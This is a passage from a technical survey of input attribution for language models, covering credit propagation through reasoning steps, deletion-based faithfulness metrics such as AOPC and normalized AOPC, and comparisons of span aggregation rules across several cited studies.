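### Credit that passes through intermediate reasoning

All these rules can fail when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, "Three friends buy tickets at 8 dollars each" and "How much change do they get from 30 dollars?" The model writes "The tickets cost 24 dollars" and then "They get 6 dollars". The invented weights below show how much each sentence depends on the earlier ones.

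| Generated sentence | Ticket price | Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, "The tickets cost 24 dollars" | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Answer, "They get 6 dollars" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The usual approach discards the reasoning column and reports only the direct scores for the prompt. The question then looks seven times as important as the ticket price, although the answer depends on both. Deleting the ticket price but keeping the reasoning would also make the price look less important than it is, because the model could still read the 24 dollars in the reasoning. The analyst has to let the model write its reasoning again after the deletion to measure the full effect.

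CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, passes the reasoning's credit back to the prompt. The ticket price gets 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.59, and the question gets 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.41. For longer chains, let $A$ be the matrix of direct weights, with negative scores set to zero and each generated token's weights scaled to add up to 1. The total influence along all paths is

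$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

This is like starting at the answer and repeatedly stepping back to a random earlier sentence, using the weights as probabilities, until reaching the prompt. A prompt sentence's credit is the probability of ending there. To explain several output sentences, CAGE adds up the credit each prompt sentence receives from them.

The paper tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into math questions and measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit.

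| Attribution method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Deletion with likely replacements | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons across all methods and models, with an average gain of 40%. However, the measure gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly, and a model need not rely equally on every relevant sentence. In deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with smaller average gains of 11% to 16%.

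Scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns the scores into shares, so they no longer measure a change in the output. The prompt would still receive a full unit of credit even if the answer hardly depended on it. The paper argues that the scaling is essential because values can otherwise explode along the paths. In a check on 100 inputs with Qwen 3 8B, removing the scaling clearly hurt CAGE when it used sentence deletion but slightly helped when it used a method that combines attention and Integrated Gradients.

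CAGE also assumes that influence multiplies along a path. If a reasoning sentence contained two facts from different parts of the prompt and the answer used only one, both parts would receive credit at the sentence level. Working with tokens would reduce this problem but make the table much larger.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports the same loss of credit in models that reason about images. Its method, VTRACE, also follows direct and indirect paths through a matrix of pairwise scores, and it adjusts the scores so that image and text evidence can be ranked together. VTRACE outperformed earlier methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks.

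Finding which step of the reasoning led to the answer doesn't require tracing credit back to the prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats the sentences of the reasoning as sources, and AT2 again beat plain attention and gradients when it explained a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers this way. In the ticket example, such an explanation would name "The tickets cost 24 dollars" as the main source of the answer, which is more useful for checking the arithmetic than a list of prompt sentences.

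## Measuring how aggregation affects faithfulness

Comparing the faithfulness of aggregation rules requires changing the text and checking whether the model responds as the span scores predict. Most studies delete the highest-ranked text and measure how far the model's output score falls. Span length, the replacement token and the model can all change the result, even when the explanations are equally faithful.

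### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Let $f(x)$ be the output on the full text, such as the probability of the predicted class, and let $R$ be the rationale, the set of tokens that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R),$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without the selected tokens and $f(R)$ is the output when only those tokens remain. The section on cut-offs used both measures, but with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. Here, low sufficiency means that the selected text is nearly enough by itself.

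Both values depend on how much text $R$ contains. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids committing to one length. It deletes the $N$ tokens one at a time in some order $r$ and averages the fall in the output:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big].$$

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in a model's output as tokens are removed one at a time in order of their attribution scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) call it "comprehensiveness" if the highest-scoring token is removed first and "sufficiency" if the lowest-scoring one is. One of their examples is a linear model with four features that contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

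| Order of deletion | Fall after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether +0.40 is the right size for "warm and funny". The analyst can test that by comparing each span's score with the measured effect of deleting that span.

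The average also makes explanations of long texts harder to tell apart. If one word decides the output, ranking it third gives an AOPC of 0.80 in a text of 10 words but 0.98 in a text of 100. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by deleting only the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens.

### Long spans delete more text

Suppose the model in the running example adds up one effect per token and the attribution scores are exactly right. Deleting "in the second half of the story", the top span under the sum, lowers the output by 0.42. Deleting "warm and funny", the top span under the mean, lowers it by 0.40. A test that deletes only the top span would therefore score the sum 0.02 higher than the mean, but the sum's span has seven tokens and the mean's has three.

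The same problem affects AOPC. The analyst can treat each deleted span as one step, or plot the drop in the model's output against the number of tokens deleted. The table shows both for the 14 tokens in the three spans. The last column uses linear interpolation between the results for whole spans.

| Rule | Order of deletion | AOPC by span | AOPC by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | C, B, A | 0.73 | 0.49 |
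| Mean | B, C, A | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Absmax | A, B, C | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The sum gives a slightly higher AOPC by span, and the mean gives a clearly higher AOPC by token. This ordering is guaranteed for an additive model with exact scores, because deleting the spans with the largest sums first maximizes AOPC by span, while deleting those with the largest means first maximizes AOPC by token. Matching the number of deleted tokens keeps long spans from gaining an advantage through size alone, but it also favors the mean.

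Random spans of equal length are a useful second comparison. The next table shows the effect of deleting each span minus the average effect of deleting any span of the same length in the sentence.

| First span deleted | Tokens | Fall | Average fall for runs of that length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (sum) | 7 | 0.42 | 0.28 | +0.14 |
| B (mean) | 3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | +0.24 |
| A (absmax) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

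A long span can still score well in this comparison, but only if its words affect the model's output more than the surrounding text does. Fixing the span length would not solve the problem, because the sum and the mean would then rank spans identically, though the test could still compare the sum with absmax.

### What replaces the deleted words

When a phrase is deleted, part of the change in output may come from the odd wording left behind rather than the loss of the phrase. Edin and colleagues list this among the main criticisms of deletion tests. Du, Liu and colleagues found in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) that deleting irrelevant words or phrases sometimes caused a large drop in the output because it broke the grammar. They therefore used their deletion test only on whole sentences.

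Random spans are a useful control here too, because deleting them also damages the text. If the text is long enough, random phrases of the same grammatical type and length as the span being tested are a better control than runs of words such as "funny in the".

The analyst also has to decide what to put in place of the deleted tokens. Liu and colleagues ran their whole benchmark twice, once with vectors of zeros and once with padding tokens that kept the length and word positions the same. The benchmark's two tests measured the log-probability of the last word, one in a story passage and the other in an English translation. The table leaves out the minus signs in their results, so higher values mean the method found more influential tokens. Temperature Scope, one of their own methods, measures how strongly each token affects the model's confidence.

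| Method | Stories, Gemma-3 1B, zeros | Stories, Gemma-3 1B, padding | Translation, Gemma-3 4B, zeros | Translation, Gemma-3 4B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

On the stories, a large gap between the methods disappears with padding. On the translations, Temperature Scope moves from last to first among the three attribution methods. Both runs used the same explanations, so the replacement alone caused these changes. Liu and colleagues report that their broader conclusion still held, because one of their methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations with padding. Still, a small gap between two aggregation rules is weak evidence that one is better until it also appears with a second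 replacement.

GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text marker instead. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid markers for the start or end of a text because models can give them a lot of attention regardless of the text's content.

Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion, as in the MExGen comparison. If the analyst ranks spans by the effect of deleting each one, using the same replacement as the test, the first deletion is guaranteed to be the best possible one. That ranking is a useful reference for other aggregation rules, but its high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

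### Why AOPC values mislead across models

The highest possible AOPC for the linear model above was 0.75. Edin and colleagues compare it with a second linear model, whose features contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A perfect explanation of that model scores higher, at 0.90, only because the model relies more heavily on one feature. They also consider two models in which the features work in pairs, with one pair contributing 0.7 and the other 0.3.

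| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either feature in a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features in a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the last model scores higher than the best ranking for the model above it, because deleting just one member of a pair has the full effect in the last model and no effect in the other.

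The highest possible AOPC varies as much between real classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on the same kind of review as the test set. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) corrects for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can reach:

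$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the minimum, which puts the result between 0 and 1. Finding the exact limits requires checking every order, which is feasible only for short texts. Edin and colleagues also use a beam search, which builds up the order one token at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders. It takes about $BN^2$ model runs. A beam of five was enough on four of the five longer datasets, but the news topics dataset needed 1,000.

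Normalising AOPC often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. On the news data, the rank correlation between models' comprehensiveness scores under AOPC and NAOPC was 0.25. For attribution methods applied to the same model, the correlation was 0.90. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalisation unnecessary for ranking methods within one model.

That advice also applies to comparing aggregation rules on a single text, because both rules have the same AOPC limits. Over many texts, however, normalising can change which rule scores higher on average. Suppose the sum beats absmax by 0.10 on a text where AOPC can vary by 0.5, and loses by 0.06 on another where AOPC can vary by only 0.1. The sum's average advantage is +0.02 before normalising and −0.20 after. Raw averages give more weight to texts where deletion order matters most, so both averages are worth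 reporting.

For spans, the limits should come from orders of whole spans, since no aggregation rule can produce an order that splits a span. Calculating them exactly therefore takes little compute when there are few spans. Three spans have only six orders, which together require eight model outputs. In the additive version of the running example, AOPC by token ranges from 0.34 to 0.60. After normalisation, it is 1.00 for the mean, 0.57 for the sum and 0.43 for absmax.

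### A fair test of two aggregation rules

A test of aggregation has to hold everything else constant:

1. Fix the model, texts, target, token scores and span boundaries, and choose the two rules in advance.
2. Rank the spans under each rule and delete whole spans in that order. Compare the rules after the same number of deleted tokens, interpolating where a span ends on either side of that number.
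3. Delete random spans of the same lengths and report how far each rule exceeds them.
4. Repeat the test with a second replacement token.
5. Subtract one rule's result from the other's on each text, then report the average difference with a confidence interval.

The last step matters because deletion affects some texts much more than others, whichever rule the analyst uses. Liu and colleagues compared their methods with established ones this way, using 1,000 passages per dataset. On story passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, their best method beat gradient times input by 0.036, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.048. Treating the two averages as independent would have given a margin of error of roughly 0.03 instead of 0.012. On translations with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the difference was 0.025, but the interval included zero.

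They used the results to pick the best of their three methods and the best of two established ones, then tested the difference on the same passages. This slightly favors their methods, because three candidates have more chances to benefit from luck than two. An analyst who wants to try all six aggregation rules should choose the finalists on one set of texts and compare them on another.

The analyst should also report how often the two rules rank the spans differently. If the rules agree on 90% of texts, the difference on those texts is zero, which makes the average gap look small. For rules that discard signs, the absolute size of the change in output is a better measure than AOPC. Deleting text with high absolute scores can raise the output, as in the dementia study, and this lowers AOPC even if the text was highly influential.

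### Single tokens against span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein's *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (2024) is an early account of the comparison discussed in the first section, which tested single tokens, token pairs and span pairs at matched lengths. Their 2025 paper and Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, report the same experiments, so the three count as one piece of evidence.

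The tasks were natural language inference (the SNLI dataset) and fact-checking (FEVER), in which a model reads a claim alongside some evidence. Each pair has one token or span from each part of the input. With two models, two datasets and three attribution techniques, there were 12 comparisons:

- When the researchers deleted the selected text, single tokens were best in seven cases and token pairs in five. Span pairs never won.
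- When they kept only the selected text, span pairs were best in seven cases and single tokens in three.

The abstract's claim that token explanations are the most faithful holds only for the deletion test. The advantage of span pairs on sufficiency is uncertain. The paper's formula for sufficiency counts the predictions that stay the same, so higher values should be better, but the plots mark lower values as better. Span pairs have the advantage only if the plots show predictions that changed. On FEVER, they also struggled to beat randomly chosen span pairs.

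Aggregation was only one of the differences between the explanations. To build span pairs, Sun and colleagues scored every pair of tokens across the two parts, grouped strongly connected tokens with a clustering algorithm, and joined neighbouring tokens within each group, so the scores also helped to choose the spans. They describe a span pair's score as the average over its token pairs, but their formula divides by the number of tokens instead. If every token pair had the same score, two three-word spans would score three times as high as two single words. Long spans may therefore have ranked higher than they would have under a true mean.

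The evidence on human agreement also looks weaker when the explanations are compared with random selections. This table shows how well, in percent, each explanation matched the tokens that people marked, averaged over the three attribution techniques.

| Model and dataset | Single tokens | Random tokens | Span pairs | Random span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
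| BERT, FEVER | 58.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 70.0 | 73.3 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 56.4 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.5 |

Span pairs agree with people better than single tokens do in every row, but they beat random span pairs in only two. Random span pairs also beat random tokens in three rows. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from selecting connected text in both halves of the input, regardless of the attribution scores. On BART and SNLI, the scores do appear to improve agreement.

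Span pairs did help with a different task, in which Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with the explanations marked in its input. Span pairs gave the best results in nine of 12 cases and raised the F1 score by up to 7.9 points. This shows that the marked text carried useful information about the answers, but the second model could use this information even if the first had not relied on it.

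### Summed word scores in recurrent networks

Du and colleagues designed a method called REAT for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. REAT measures what each word adds to the network's internal state and how much of that addition survives to the end of the text. They tested it on 142 film-review texts, each made of two sentences joined by "but". For each text, they deleted the sentence with the higher score and measured the fall in the predicted probability. For the other methods in the table, they added up word scores to get sentence scores.

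| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the raw gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

REAT was best on all three networks. Du and colleagues argue that the other methods did worse because their word scores were not faithful enough and adding them moved the result further from the model's behaviour. But REAT's own sentence score is also a sum. Let $h_t$ be the internal state after word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ the share of the previous state that the network keeps at that word. For a phrase made up of the first two words, leaving out the later forgetting and the output weights that both scores share, the word scores add up to

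$$(h_2 - \alpha_2 h_1) + \alpha_2(h_1 - \alpha_1 h_0) = h_2 - \alpha_2\alpha_1 h_0,$$

which is exactly REAT's formula for the phrase. The middle terms cancel in the same way for longer phrases. The experiment therefore compares attribution methods that all use the same aggregation rule. It suggests that better word scores give better sums, and it provides no evidence against summing.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. On the GRU, gradient times input came within 0.01 of REAT, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Du and colleagues did not match the lengths of the deleted sentences or include a baseline that picks one of the two at random. Summing gradient norms, which are never negative, favours the longer sentence whether or not it supports the prediction.

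### Sum and maximum for examples in a prompt

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, changed the aggregation rule while keeping the token scores fixed. They gave language models prompts containing several worked examples and a question. Most of the examples fitted two rules, and one showed which rule was right. For example, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A good explanation should give the deciding example a high score.

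Ye and colleagues summed the token scores in each example for their main results. Taking the maximum instead gave the same overall trends across six tasks and six models from 2023 and 2024. They also averaged the token embeddings of each example into one vector and scored that vector as a unit. This made little difference, except for gradient times input on one task.

The paper reports exact figures for the two rules on a harder version of one task, in which Gemma-2 27B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how often the deciding example ranked first or in the top two. Random guessing would rank it first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

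| Method | First, sum | First, maximum | Top two, sum | Top two, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 14.5% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| Gradient times input | 14.9% | 9.9% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 9.9% | 22.7% | 22.3% |

Neither rule is consistently better, and the largest difference is five percentage points. Several of these results are close to chance, so the token scores contained little useful information for either rule to preserve.

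In the main experiments, deleting each example as a whole generally worked best, but it too missed many deciding examples. Ye and colleagues found out why by removing the deciding example and checking the answers. Without it, Gemma-2 2B still answered 98% of questions correctly on one task when the right rule was to pick a letter by its position, but only 0.5% when the rule was to pick the odd one out. The model had a default rule, so removing the deciding example changed nothing when the default was right. Here too, a small deletion effect does not prove that the model ignored the text.

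### How these results can all hold

Single tokens can do better than spans in deletion tests even when the span scores are correct. In the additive version of the running example, deleting "not", "warm" and "funny" lowers the output by 1.00, while deleting "warm and funny" lowers it by 0.40. Both deletions remove three tokens, and every score is exact. A token ranking can pick the strongest words from anywhere in the text, but a span has to include every word between its ends, even weak ones such as "and". Spans have this disadvantage under every aggregation rule.

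Keeping only the selected text is a different test, because the model then has to interpret those words without the rest. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why span pairs did better on that test. FRESH, which trained new classifiers on excerpts, found no clear disadvantage to keeping words together.

Ye and colleagues got similar results for the sum and maximum, as one would also expect from their prompts and scores. Their examples follow a common template and have similar lengths, so the sum has little length bias. Gradient norms are never negative, so strong scores can't cancel. In a review that contains "not at all bad" next to a long, weakly positive phrase, the spans differ in length and signed scores can cancel, so the sum and maximum can easily disagree.

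Scoring an example as a unit had a small effect, but the effect may be larger for phrases. Averaging embeddings differs from removing the example, and summed word scores can differ widely from a phrase's direct score when the words interact. The speech study and Jin and colleagues' tests of Sampling and Occlusion both favoured direct scoring, but neither measured faithfulness.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons of aggregation rules in earlier sections, such as those for training documents and citations, do not measure the effect of deleting a span. Together with the running example, they still suggest that the choice of rule matters most when span lengths differ widely or when strong scores have opposite signs. The texts sampled for the paired test should therefore include enough of both cases.
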